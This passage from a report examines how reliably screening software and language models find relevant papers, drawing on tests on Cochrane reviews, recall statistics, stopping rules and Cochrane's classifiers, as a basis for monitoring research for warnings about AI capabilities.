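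An institute could close the corpus artificially by treating each month or year as a separate collection, but it would then have to choose between getting results sooner and reading fewer papers. Suppose a year has 100,000 papers, 100 of them relevant, and the ranking puts all 100 among the first 5,000. To confirm 95% recall, readers would still have to go through about 37,300 of the other 95,000 at random, which would take 3,100 hours, and the confirmation would arrive after the year was over. A single month has about 8,300 papers, eight of them relevant. After finding all eight, readers would have to go through 95% of the remaining papers to rule out a ninth, which would bring recall below 95%. With a target of 70%, they would still have to read more than half.

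Cormack and Grossman designed one method, S-CAL, for collections that may be endless. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam write that people label a sample of the ranked documents, with a smaller share taken further down the ranking. S-CAL missed its target in every run by Repke and colleagues but reached 98% recall in Fletcher and Stevenson's tests on medical reviews. These results are hard to interpret, and both sets of tests used finite collections.

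The rules also assume that all the labels follow the same definition of relevance. As the standard for a warning rises, early finds that no longer meet it stay in the count, and a team might report high recall mainly because it found papers that no longer matter. If a new kind of danger appears, papers that readers correctly rejected earlier may become relevant, and testing the unread papers won't find them. The team would have to relabel the old papers and start the count again.

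The third assumption is that the labels are correct, and teams can do more about this one than about the others. If a reader recognises only 80% of the warnings they read, the test can show at most that the team has found 95% of the papers this reader would recognise, which is 76% of the real total. The Redgrave team's quality check failed in the same way. False alarms have the opposite effect. They count as finds in the random sample, so the team may never pass the test and stop unless a second reader removes them.

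Comparisons of stopping rules also depend on correct labels, since they score each rule against labels from earlier human screening. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (2025) acknowledges that such labels probably contain errors, because screeners get tired and tend to include too many papers. Even the 2020 rule's clean record therefore means only that it found at least the target share of the papers earlier screeners marked as relevant.

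## Language models as screeners for Cochrane reviews

Stopping rules exist because people read slowly. A language model can screen every abstract in a large collection within hours, accepting or rejecting each one, so nobody has to decide where to stop. People then read only the papers it accepts, so the danger is that it rejects relevant ones. Medical researchers have tested language models as screeners many times, often on Cochrane reviews, with results ranging from better than human to unusable.

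A Cochrane review is a systematic review of a single health question. Cochrane's database carries just one review on each topic, which its authors are meant to update as new evidence and valid criticism arrive, according to Absolutely Maybe, a blog by one of Cochrane's founders. Screeners, usually at least two per abstract, first reject search results whose titles and abstracts clearly don't fit the question. They then read the full text of the rest to decide which studies to include. Because each published review lists its criteria and included studies, a tester can repeat the search, have a model screen the results and count how many of the included studies it keeps.

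### Two results that seem to conflict

A team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto built otto-SR, a system that automates several stages of a systematic review. It relies on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is now superseded, and the team had not released otto-SR publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint from June 2025 that the team later revised, reports a test of the system on 32,357 search results from five reviews. Otto-SR had a recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers working in pairs. Its specificity, the share of irrelevant records that it correctly rejected, was 97.9%, compared with 98.1% for the pairs.

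If otto-SR did equally well on the 100,000 AI papers in the earlier example, it would find about 97 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 2,100 others. A small team could check the resulting 2,200 or so papers.

The team also had otto-SR repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 search results. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. If the original reviews had missed all 50 extra studies, their recall would be 56%. Their recall was probably higher, since otto-SR was also updating the reviews and some of the 50 may have appeared after the original searches. With the extra studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

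The team has described the same screening figures in different ways. In the first version of the abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced on the site infoDOCKET, otto-SR "outperformed" pairs of people. The revised version mentions only "high performance", but Cao's May 2026 conference abstract still calls the performance "superhuman".

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, concluded that people still need to read every abstract. They repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews, which returned 144,120 abstracts, and had GPT-5 rank the abstracts for each review. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and has since been superseded. Each prompt contained the review's criteria and one example of an included study. The abstracts included 535 main reports of included studies and 588 supplementary publications, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. They had decided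 beforehand that the ranking would be highly useful if all of these were in the top 500 or the top 15%.

GPT-5 placed 79.4% of the main reports and 65.1% of the supplementary publications in the top 15%. A team would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach the lowest-ranked main report and 96% to reach the lowest-ranked supplementary publication.

Sung and colleagues also tested ASReview, a program that uses active learning, on the ten most recent reviews. ASReview couldn't take written criteria, so they gave it three included studies to start from and then labelled each abstract it showed them. They stopped after 500 abstracts per review, having read at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts and found 373 of the 419 relevant publications (89%). Using ASReview found more relevant publications per abstract read than reading GPT-5's top 15% did, though it was tested on fewer reviews. The other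 46 publications might have turned up soon after the 500th abstract or near the end.

### How both results can hold

The position of the last relevant study is a very harsh measure. Suppose a ranking puts nearly all relevant studies near the top but scatters $m$ of them at random through the list. On average, the lowest of these will be at a depth of

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

If eight relevant reports are scattered at random through the ranking, the last of them will on average be 8/9, or 89%, of the way down. Eight badly ranked reports out of 535 would therefore be enough to produce the 89% that Sung and colleagues found. A yes-or-no classifier that missed the same eight reports would have a recall of 98.5%, which its developers would call excellent.

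The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because GPT-5's ranking was clearly worse by any measure. It left 110 of the 535 main reports outside the top 15%, whereas otto-SR, with an older model, found nearly 97% of the relevant records while accepting only about 2% of the irrelevant ones.

How the researchers used the model probably explains much of the rest. Ranking abstracts requires a model to judge them consistently against one another, whereas classifying an abstract only requires comparing it with the criteria. The largest search had 39,132 abstracts, far too many for one prompt. Sung and colleagues don't explain how GPT-5 produced the ranking, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might have improved it.

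In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) found that models had higher recall when records were uploaded in batches. GPT-5.4's recall on 1,131 records was 82.6% when they split the records into files of about 100, and 66.8% when they uploaded all the records at once. Gemini 3's recall fell from 77.2% to 66.1% in the same comparison.

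The wording of the prompt matters too. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, all now superseded, on 23 Cochrane reviews, using prompts that ranged from neutral to an "extreme" bias towards inclusion. A stronger bias led the models to accept more records, and precision tended to fall as recall rose. With a "heavy" bias, even GPT-3.5 found every relevant study in a subset of 800 records. GPT-5 may need such a bias more than some other models, since *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro where high recall is crucial and GPT-5 where false alarms are the main worry.

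The two teams also used different reference labels. In the 12-review exercise, people re-examined the disagreements, so otto-SR got credit for eligible studies that the original reviews didn't include. Sung and colleagues treated the published lists as complete, so an eligible but unlisted study that GPT-5 ranked near the top counted as irrelevant and pushed the listed studies down. Their labels also included protocols and other secondary publications, which may look less relevant than the main report of a trial. This can't be the main explanation for the low ranks, because many main reports also ranked low, for reasons Sung and colleagues could not work out.

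### What human screeners miss

The claim that software outperforms people depends on how well people screen, and estimates of that vary widely. The best evidence on single screeners is *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020), a randomised trial run on a Cochrane crowdsourcing platform. In the trial, 280 people made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners' recall averaged 86.6%.

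Sanghera and colleagues cite a recall of 97% from the same trial for two people screening each abstract. This is close to the 98% one would expect if the two made independent mistakes, since both would then miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%. But people did worse in other tests. The best of three researchers who screened for Sanghera and colleagues had a recall of 77.5%. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, the review's lead author had a recall of 82% to 83%, as did a team of four trained assistants who divided the records among themselves.

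otto-SR's 96.7% is therefore far better than the 81.7% of the pairs in its own test, but no better than the 97% from the trial. The figures come from different reviews, so neither is clearly the right comparison. As in the Verizon experiment, the reference labels matter too, because later screeners, whether people or models, lose points wherever they read a criterion differently from the original authors. "Superhuman" is too strong a word for this evidence. It does suggest that a well-designed model workflow can match a pair of trained screeners, which would be a considerable improvement for an institute that can afford only one reader for AI papers, or none.

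### Review questions matter more than models

Medical reviews usually ask about a defined treatment in a defined group of patients. Software engineering is closer than medicine to AI research, both in its subject matter and in how loosely researchers use terms. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine models on 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews, with the original human screening decisions. All nine models are superseded. The two smallest did badly, one because it accepted nearly every paper. The table compares the range among the other seven models with the range among the reviews. Each review's figure covers all nine models.

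| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by model | 72% | 74% |
| Accuracy, by review | 34% | 85% |
| Recall, by model | 38% | 66% |
| Recall, by review | 28% | 86% |

Accuracy differed by two percentage points between the best and worst of the seven models, but by 51 points between review questions. Part of the larger spread arose because two of the datasets contained only included papers, but accuracy also varied widely among the other datasets. In the review most like early-warning screening, about 1% of the papers were relevant, and the models averaged 57% recall and 3% precision.

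GPT-4.1, the model behind otto-SR, had an average recall of 60% on these software engineering reviews. The same model can miss 3% of relevant papers in one test and 40% in another. Huotala and colleagues used one general prompt and didn't tune it for recall, while the otto-SR team built a whole workflow. The software engineering reviews also had a median of only three inclusion criteria, and a model can't apply a distinction that the written criteria leave out.

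Huotala and colleagues considered a model useful if it had at least 95% recall at about 50% precision, and none did. Early warning needs less precision, because an institute could tolerate 20 false alarms for every real warning. Newer models would probably have higher recall on these reviews, but differences between questions are likely to persist, since vague criteria are hard for any reader to apply. Sanghera and colleagues also found large differences between reviews, and the reviews on which models had low recall tended to be hard for people too, though the correlation was weak.

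For AI papers, this means each kind of danger needs its own test. A model that finds 97% of papers on automated hacking may do much worse on deception, where researchers disagree about what the word means.

### How many known relevant papers a test needs

Many published tests contain too few relevant papers to show high recall. In *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Water Research tested five older models on 500 records about urban green space and mental health, only eight of which were relevant. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large found all eight. DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, 97%, but found only three.

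Finding eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's true recall is $R$, and the test papers are a random sample of relevant papers, the chance that it finds all $n$ of them is $R^n$. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall at which this chance is just 5%:

$$R_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For eight papers this gives 0.69. A model that misses three relevant papers in ten would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score, so the test can't rule out a recall of 70%. To find how many papers a test needs, turn the formula round:

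$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

To show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%, a model has to find every relevant paper in a test that contains 59 of them. Showing at least 99% recall, the level that Cochrane requires, takes 299 relevant papers, again with none missed. If the model misses any, the test has to be larger.

| Relevant papers missed | Needed to show 90% recall | Needed to show 95% recall | Needed to show 99% recall |
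|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good model can easily fail at the minimum. A model with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of finding all 59 relevant papers, and even one with 99% recall would fail almost half the time. An institute that wants a fair chance of confirming 95% recall needs a larger test set, and it has to fix the size and the number of allowed misses in advance. If it keeps adding papers until the model passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

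The rarity of relevant papers is again the obstacle for early warning. If one paper in 1,000 is relevant, an institute would have to label about 59,000 randomly chosen papers to get 59 warnings, and three years' worth of papers to get 299. It could instead collect well-known warnings by hand, but a model will probably find those more easily than an obscure paper with a dull title. The calculation also assumes that the test papers represent everything the system is looking for. If all 59 are about hacking, a perfect score is evidence only that the system can find papers about hacking. No test of this kind covers papers lost before screening.

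### Leaked test data and weak reporting

A test also overstates recall if its answers influenced the system. This happens most simply when researchers repeatedly adjust a prompt, check its score on the test and report the best one. The Norwegian researchers refined their prompt by looking at outputs for the same 500 records they used for scoring, and they warn that their results may be somewhat too good. If the test uses a published review, the model may also have seen the list of included studies during training.

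*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) covers 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. Researchers can avoid tuning a prompt to the test set by setting that set aside before they work on the prompt. The studies did not report this precaution for 99.8% of the tasks, though some researchers may have taken it without mentioning it. Completeness of reporting, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. For almost half of the tasks, the researchers claimed that the model was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications.

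In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) screened 42,981 records for a review of methods that automate literature reviews, a topic that includes a good deal of computer science. They tested 22 openly available models and many combinations of them on a sample that they had labelled by hand, then picked the most precise combination with a recall of 100%. The whole labelled set of 2,000 contained only 52 relevant records, so even finding all of them would have shown only that recall was probably at least about 94%. The combination is also likely to do worse on other records, because it was picked for its perfect recall on these.

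Zabaleta and Lin then checked a random 500 of the 36,816 records that the combination had rejected and found two relevant ones. Elusion was therefore only 0.4%, but that implies about 147 missed records. Since the combination had found 1,819, its estimated recall was roughly 93%. The 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 77% to 99%, because the sample contained only two misses. The check was still worth making, and few other teams made one.

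Simple changes to the prompt also improved screening in this study. Instructing the models to apply explicit inclusion criteria raised their scores by 17% on a measure that favours recall over precision. Also asking them for explicit reasoning about exclusion brought the gain to 29%. Adding a few labelled examples didn't help consistently.

### Tests of models released in 2026

Newer models have scored well on some tests. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three areas of materials science. The five proprietary models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) between 93% and 98% in every area.

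However, a model with high balanced accuracy can still miss relevant papers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the narrowest topic, lithium extraction with one class of materials. Together with its other scores, this implies that it rejected almost every irrelevant paper but found only about 88% of the relevant ones. That estimate is uncertain because each topic had only 200 to 440 labelled papers. Li and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, and the models might have found more relevant papers at a higher one.

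Screening with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.0041 per abstract. At that price, screening a year's 100,000 AI papers would cost around $410, so an institute could afford to screen each paper several times, with the same model or different ones.

The study by Figalová and colleagues is a harder test and more like screening for early warning. The review it used was about the meaning of gaze in social interaction, so a paper could mention eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant. The models screened the papers while the review was still under way, so its final decisions can't have been in their training data. Across seven complete runs with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall ranged from 66% to 84%. When GPT-5.4 received the records in files of 100, it did about as well as the human screeners and kept a similar number for full reading.

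Even these recall figures may be too high, because the researchers read a paper's full text only if at least one of four screenings, two by people and two by models, had kept its record. The calculation therefore left out any relevant paper that all four rejected.

Figalová and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and files. The two runs had almost the same recall but differed on 94 records, including 29 relevant papers that only one run had kept. Keeping every record that either run accepted would have raised recall from about 83% to 87%, with roughly 50 more records to read. GPT-5.4 rejected the remaining 13% of relevant papers both times, so further runs would probably recover only some of them.

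Combining different models can help more, because they don't all make the same mistakes. Sanghera and colleagues found 60 pairings of models or prompts that missed no relevant records in their 800-record subset, with a precision of up to 46%. But about a third of the records in that subset were relevant. Across all 119,691 search results, where relevant records were rare, combinations of models had a precision between 0.3% and 14%. At 14%, a reader would check about 700 AI papers to find 100 warnings, and at 0.3% more than 33,000. Adding another model costs a few hundred dollars in computing, but paying people to read the extra false alarms can cost far more.

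## The search for every relevant paper on post-traumatic stress

A recall figure does not show which papers a search missed or what they had in common. A team at Utrecht University, whose researchers also develop the screening program ASReview, looked into this by trying to find every study of how post-traumatic stress symptoms rise and fall in the months and years after a traumatic event. AI-assisted methods added ten relevant studies that the team would probably have missed otherwise. These methods helped most with papers that lacked the usual keywords, used unusual phrasing or appeared in poorly indexed places.

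### Eight ways of searching

van de Schoot, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *The hunt for the last relevant paper*, first repeated the database search from an earlier review, which returned 6,701 records. In all they used eight strategies. Besides conventional database searches, these included snowballing (following citations from papers already found), searches of full texts, and semantic search in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. AI-aided methods brought in another 3,822 records, and the team ended up with 126 relevant studies.

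The ten extra studies came from all the AI-assisted strategies together. If they are among the 126, the other methods found at most 116, a recall of 92%. Their true recall could be even lower, because nobody knows how many studies all eight strategies missed. The preprint of *The Hunt for the Last Relevant Paper* says some may still be missing and calls the search a never-ending process. The yield was also low, with about 380 extra records to read for each extra study. At a minute per record, that takes over six hours. That is a long time to spend on one more study in a review, but a serious warning would justify it.

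In *Updated PTSS dataset for the FORAS project*, Coimbra and Neeleman report that two people and an AI system screened the records, and three other researchers settled disagreements. According to the preprint, active learning and a language model each found relevant papers that the human screeners had overlooked. But according to *FORAS*, the project's web page at Utrecht University, combining people with active learning did not necessarily find more papers than other ways of screening, though reviewers trusted the combination more and enjoyed the work more. Trust is a poor substitute for measuring recall, since the STAIRS lawyers also trusted their searches.

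### Time to discovery

Simulations that replay old labels, as if a person were screening, can show how hard each paper is to find. A paper's time to discovery is the number of records that a reader has to screen before reaching it. Averaged over $S$ runs with different settings, the figure for paper $i$ is

$$\overline{TD}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} TD_{i,s}$$

Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, applied this to a review of methods for predicting software faults, in which 48 of the 5,920 records were relevant. They ran ten models. Each combined a feature extractor, which turns text into numbers, with a classifier, which uses those numbers to score records.

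Finding the easiest paper took 26 records on average, the second-hardest 467 and the hardest 1,682. With ASReview's default model, the second-hardest paper came at about record 528 and the hardest at about record 1,318, so a reader would typically have screened almost 800 irrelevant records in a row before reaching the hardest one. A rule that stops after 50 or 200 irrelevant records would have missed it.

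Byrne and colleagues then ran the default model 48 times, each time starting it with a different relevant paper to learn from. The hardest paper's time to discovery had a standard deviation of only 20 records across these runs, compared with 1,076 across the ten models. This is probably because the software quickly finds the same easy papers whichever paper it starts with, so its training data are much the same after a few dozen labels.

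The feature extractor mattered more than the classifier because it determines which papers the software treats as similar. One extractor, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The other two, Doc2Vec and SBERT, are meant to capture meaning. If the extractor loses whatever makes a paper relevant, no classifier can recover it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on the order in which papers turned up was 0.38 for the extractor and 0.17 for the classifier. Even the 0.17 may partly reflect the extractor, because all the significant differences between classifiers involved naive Bayes, which worked only with TF-IDF.

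Relevant papers generally took longer to find with Doc2Vec. SBERT did not do significantly better than word counts, so software that represents meaning is not automatically better at finding odd papers. Current language models, however, are far stronger than SBERT. The comparison used only one collection, and Byrne and colleagues did not investigate why the hardest papers were hard to find, so human labelling errors could explain some of them.

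A larger simulation is more encouraging. *Active learning-based systematic reviewing using switching classification models* (Teijema, Hofstee and colleagues, 2023) used 46,376 records on relapse in depression. Only 63 of them were relevant, about 0.14%, which is close to the 0.1% assumed here for early warnings. The software had found 95% of the relevant records after 5% of all records, or about 2,300, had been screened. However, the researchers had first filled in missing abstracts and corrected labels in two rounds of checks, and a live monitor would have to work with messier data.

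### Why the same kinds of paper go missing

Screening software usually works from only the title and abstract, so its results depend on how well the abstract describes the paper. Byrne and colleagues cite a study by Harmsen and others in which an abstract's quality and coherence affected how long active learning took to find the paper. Language models have the same difficulty. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, a model screened 370 records on treating blood clots in liver patients and found 86% of the relevant ones. Most of the relevant papers it missed had abstracts that did not clearly describe the methods or the patients. The confidence interval, 65% to 97%, suggests only about three misses, so this is limited evidence. Simulations provide even less evidence about papers with no abstract, since researchers tend to remove those records or fill in the missing abstracts.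 Byrne and colleagues deleted one such record.

The STAIRS searchers missed documents that used unusual vocabulary, and the Utrecht search shows that scientific papers pose the same problem. Semantic and full-text searches help because they can find a paper whose title and abstract lack the expected words.

Papers in unindexed journals never reach the screening software unless someone searches elsewhere. Routine data cleaning can also remove them. *Re-labeled PTSS dataset* (van de Schoot, Coimbra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the collection behind the original review shrank from 7,511 records to 4,544 after stricter removal of duplicates and new requirements, including a persistent identifier such as a DOI. Many of the 2,967 lost records were presumably duplicates, but any paper without an identifier was also removed, whatever it contained.

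The evidence on language is weaker. *2-ASAP*, a Utrecht University page about a related project, lists the over-representation of English-language studies from Western countries among the main biases in systematic reviewing, but gives no measurement of it.

Active learning can add its own bias. Teijema and colleagues explain that relevant papers may form several clusters with different wording. A classifier trained on many papers from one cluster may overfit to it, and can begin to find papers in another cluster only after someone has found the first one there. Cormack and Grossman's simulations suggest that this need not happen often, at least within a topic that is already defined.

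Teijema and colleagues found that switching models partway through screening generally worked better than using the default model alone. Byrne and colleagues add that this was especially true when the feature extractor changed. *Technology assisted reviews*, a 2018 proposal, notes that active learning tends to level off after finding 80% to 90% of the relevant documents. It proposes that the software then ask the reviewer yes-or-no questions about whether the missing documents would mention particular entities. Reviewers can answer such questions when they know the subject, but they could hardly do so for a danger nobody has thought of.

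### Random and systematic misses

Two systems with the same recall can differ greatly in what they lose. Suppose that three papers report each new AI capability and that both systems find 80% of all papers. The first system misses papers at random, so the chance that it misses all three papers on a capability is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or less than 1%. The second finds every paper on four-fifths of the capabilities and none on the other fifth, perhaps because their authors use terms it does not recognise. It misses 20% of the capabilities completely. Out of 50 capabilities, the first system would probably miss none and the second would miss ten.

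Rerunning the first system would recover many of the papers it missed, but rerunning the second would recover none. Systematic misses like the second system's also make recall harder to measure, because another search that misses the same kinds of papers won't reveal them.

Missing a few papers may be harmless in a medical review. Teijema and colleagues recalculated the depression meta-analysis twice, first without the last 5% of studies that the software found and then without the last 10%. The main conclusions stayed the same, though a single missing study changed one subgroup result from barely significant to barely not significant. They infer that stopping early carries no particular risk of losing critical information, but one review is not enough to support such a broad conclusion. Byrne and colleagues cite other work in which missing papers did change a meta-analysis.

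The depression result held because a pooled average changes little when six of 63 studies drop out, as long as those six broadly agree with the rest. An early warning can depend on a single paper, so missing that paper can change the answer, as in the patent search.

### Broader and narrower searches

Better ranking doesn't help find papers that the search missed. A broader search could find them, and ranking should keep the extra screening manageable by pushing most of the extra records to the bottom. Swab (2026) tested this on ten completed reviews, mostly in health. She took one database search from each, broadened nine and narrowed the tenth, and simulated screening with ASReview. The table shows five of the reviews, with the narrower search first in each cell.

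| Review | Records retrieved | Relevant papers retrieved | Records screened to find 95% of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a class of drugs | 771 / 1,709 | 105 / 105 | 225 / 247 |
| Chronic illness and workplace policy | 735 / 3,879 | 24 / 24 | 356 / 883 |
| Sustainability in intensive care | 412 / 13,812 | 53 / 61 | 120 / 557 |
| Training on emergency department flow | 2,565 / 4,753 | 38 / 40 | 997 / 1,107 |
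| AI ethics | 9,561 / 18,663 | 28 / 36 | 549 / 2,346 |

The broader search added at most 35 records to the reading for the four reviews of quantitative studies. The broader search on intensive care retrieved 34 times as many records but required less than five times as much reading. Broadening was less efficient for the AI ethics search, adding about 225 records for each additional relevant paper. AI ethics is the subject closest to AI research, and the narrower search had missed eight of the 36 papers.

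In the six systematic reviews, broadening the search found no more relevant papers, partly because Swab counted a paper as relevant only if the completed review had included it. Finding a paper that the original team had missed did not count. The test therefore measures the drawbacks of broad searches better than their benefits.

The reading figures also hold only if the team knows when it has found 95% of the relevant papers. Stopping after half the records meant reading 6,906 records instead of 206 in the broader intensive care search. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records kept the reading short but found only 59% of the relevant AI ethics papers, even with the broader search. A modified version of the SAFE procedure found 95% of them after 1,866 records. With the narrower search, the same procedure found 78% of the papers that the broader search could have retrieved.

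### Warnings that would be hard to find

A paper that announces a dangerous result in its abstract, in familiar terms, should be easy to find even among 100,000 others. A result reported in passing would be much harder to find. For example, a paper on a cheaper way to train AI agents might have a table in its appendix showing that the trained agent also broke into a test network. If the abstract discusses only training costs, software given only the abstract would be correct to reject the paper, so changing the classifier or the prompt won't help.

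The system would have to read full texts. If an average paper has 10,000 words, it is roughly 50 times as long as its abstract, so at the earlier price of about $410 for 100,000 abstracts, reading the same papers in full would cost around $20,000 a year. An institute could afford that, but false alarms would be a greater difficulty, because many papers mention hacking or toxins without reporting anything new.

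Finding capabilities reported in papers on other subjects, such as chemistry, requires screening a broader set of papers. arXiv received more than 40,000 submissions a month in September and October 2026, or about 500,000 a year at that rate. Screening a year's abstracts would cost about $2,000. If the software wrongly flagged 2.1% of them, as otto-SR did in its medical test, readers would have roughly 10,000 false alarms to check. The real number might be lower, since most papers on astronomy or pure mathematics are easy to reject. The system would still miss chemistry and biology papers that appear only on other servers.

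Some warnings may not appear in papers. A developer can publish a test result on a web page or in a code repository, without an abstract or a DOI, and a pipeline that requires either would discard it. Current language models can read papers in Chinese, but the pipeline will miss those papers unless someone has added their sources to the corpus.

The first report of a new kind of danger could be the hardest to find. An institute can test how hard with warnings it already has. It could remove every paper on deception from the software's training labels, mix those papers into a realistic stream, and record the time to discovery of the first one. Repeating the test for hacking, pathogens and other dangers would show how far down the ranking a reader might have to go before noticing something new. With a language model, the institute would also have to remove the danger from the written criteria,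 and the test would still be too easy if the model had learned about that danger in training.

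## Continuous monitoring of medical literature

A medical review has an end date, but an early-warning system has to keep sorting new papers for years. Two medical services already do this. Cochrane uses a classifier to pick out new clinical trials, and during the pandemic it built another for studies of COVID-19. The European Medicines Agency pays a contractor to search medical journals for reports of side effects. Cochrane's classifiers found about 99% of the relevant studies in tests, but their developers had tens of thousands of labelled examples. The agency's service has strict deadlines and regular audits, but its procedures set no target for recall.

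### Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients to treatments at random. About 90% of Cochrane reviews aim to include only such trials, so Cochrane keeps a central register of them for all its review teams. Filling the register is laborious because standard search filters can return 20 other records for every trial. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that rejects the records least likely to describe a trial. Volunteers in the Cochrane Crowd project check the rest.

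Cochrane's search specialists required the classifier to find at least 99% of trials, and they considered this more important than saving work. This was stricter than earlier practice, since Cochrane's standard search filter found 98.5% of trials in one test. Thomas and colleagues used a separate collection of records for each stage of their work.

1. Train. The classifier learned from 280,620 records, of which 20,454 were trials. Several volunteers had labelled each record, and their combined recall and precision were both above 99%.
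2. Set the threshold. The classifier scored 49,025 older records, including 1,587 trials, that specialists had labelled after checking the full papers. The developers chose the cut-off score that kept 99% of the trials.
3. Test. They applied the same cut-off to the studies included in 4,296 Cochrane reviews.

A 99% target allows at most 15 of 1,587 trials to be lost, so the trial with the 16th-lowest score determines the cut-off. With only 100 known AI warnings, the target would allow one loss, and the cut-off would depend on a single paper, the one with the second-lowest score.

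In the test, the classifier found 99.5% of 44,007 studies and lost 224, which affected 178 reviews. Thomas and colleagues counted a study as lost only if the classifier rejected every paper about it. The same rule would be sensible for AI warnings, because an institute usually needs only one of several papers on the same capability.

The 99.5% recall excludes some 14,000 studies whose records had little or no abstract. Cochrane sends such records straight to people. When the classifier also screened them, overall recall fell to 93.8%, which implies that it found only about three-quarters of the studies with short records. The 99.5% therefore applies to software and people working together, and only if the people miss nothing. It also can't account for trials that the original review teams missed.

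The classifier spared volunteers from screening 185,039 of the 449,480 records that came in during 2018, or 41%. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* (2025) reports a newer model, trained on Cochrane Crowd's labels, that saves more work with similar recall.

### Why trials are easy to label

The definition of a randomised trial doesn't depend on what earlier trials found. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, authors should also identify a randomised trial as such in the title. Volunteers can therefore label records accurately, and the effort is worthwhile because thousands of reviews can reuse each label. Most of the 224 lost studies were old, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that trial reports have become easier to recognise since CONSORT.

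They also say that probably few other study designs have labelled data of this quality. There is certainly no such data for dangerous AI capabilities. At 100 warnings a year, an institute would need about 200 years to collect as many positive examples as the trial classifier was trained on, and 16 years to collect as many as were used to set its threshold. A language model doesn't need these examples for training, but the institute would still need the 299 known warnings calculated earlier to show 99% recall.

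### COVID-19 studies and drift

Drift is a change in the incoming papers that makes a classifier or its threshold less suitable. A threshold set on last year's papers may lose recall this year because authors use new words or study new subjects. Cochrane's register of COVID-19 studies was more exposed to drift than its register of trials, because research on the disease was new and changing quickly.

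Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register*, tested for drift using records from three successive periods.

| | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March 20 to October 18, 2020 | October 19 to December 2, 2020 | January 4 to 19, 2021 |
| Records | 59,513 | 16,123 | 4,722 |
| Relevant records | 20,878 | 6,005 | 2,310 |
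| Recall | | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Reduction in screening | | 29% | 24% |

The small fall in recall could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the test runs from 98.4% to 99.3%. The 25 lost records are more informative. Twelve had only a title, and four of those were corrections or replies to studies already in the register. But three others were about mutations of the virus, and new variants soon became one of the most urgent subjects in the pandemic. Shemilt and colleagues think mutations were probably absent from the training data.

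Overall recall can hide a loss of this kind. Let $s$ be the share of relevant papers that are on a new subject. Then

$$R = (1-s)\,R_{\text{familiar}} + s\,R_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a classifier finds 99% of relevant papers on familiar subjects but only half of those on a new one. While the new subject makes up 1% of relevant papers, overall recall is 98.5%, a drop of half a percentage point, which is about the same as the margin of error in the COVID-19 test. Recall falls to 94% when the new subject's share reaches 10%, and to 87% when it reaches 25%. By the time overall recall is clearly bad, the subject is no longer new, and it is probably too late for an early warning.

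The screening team also noticed that the highest-scoring records were nearly always relevant but often weren't the treatment studies it most wanted. Shemilt and colleagues attribute this to the many observational studies in the training data. Training a monitor on past AI warnings could skew its ranking in the same way.

Shemilt and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier, resetting its threshold and testing it again at intervals, each time with records from three successive periods. People have to label everything in the last two periods, including the records that the classifier would reject. Between full tests, checking a random sample of rejected records would take less work. In the COVID-19 test, 25 of the 1,138 rejected records were relevant, so a sample of 300 would contain six or seven relevant ones on average. A sample of 300 rejected AI papers would usually contain none,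 because warnings are much rarer than relevant COVID-19 records.

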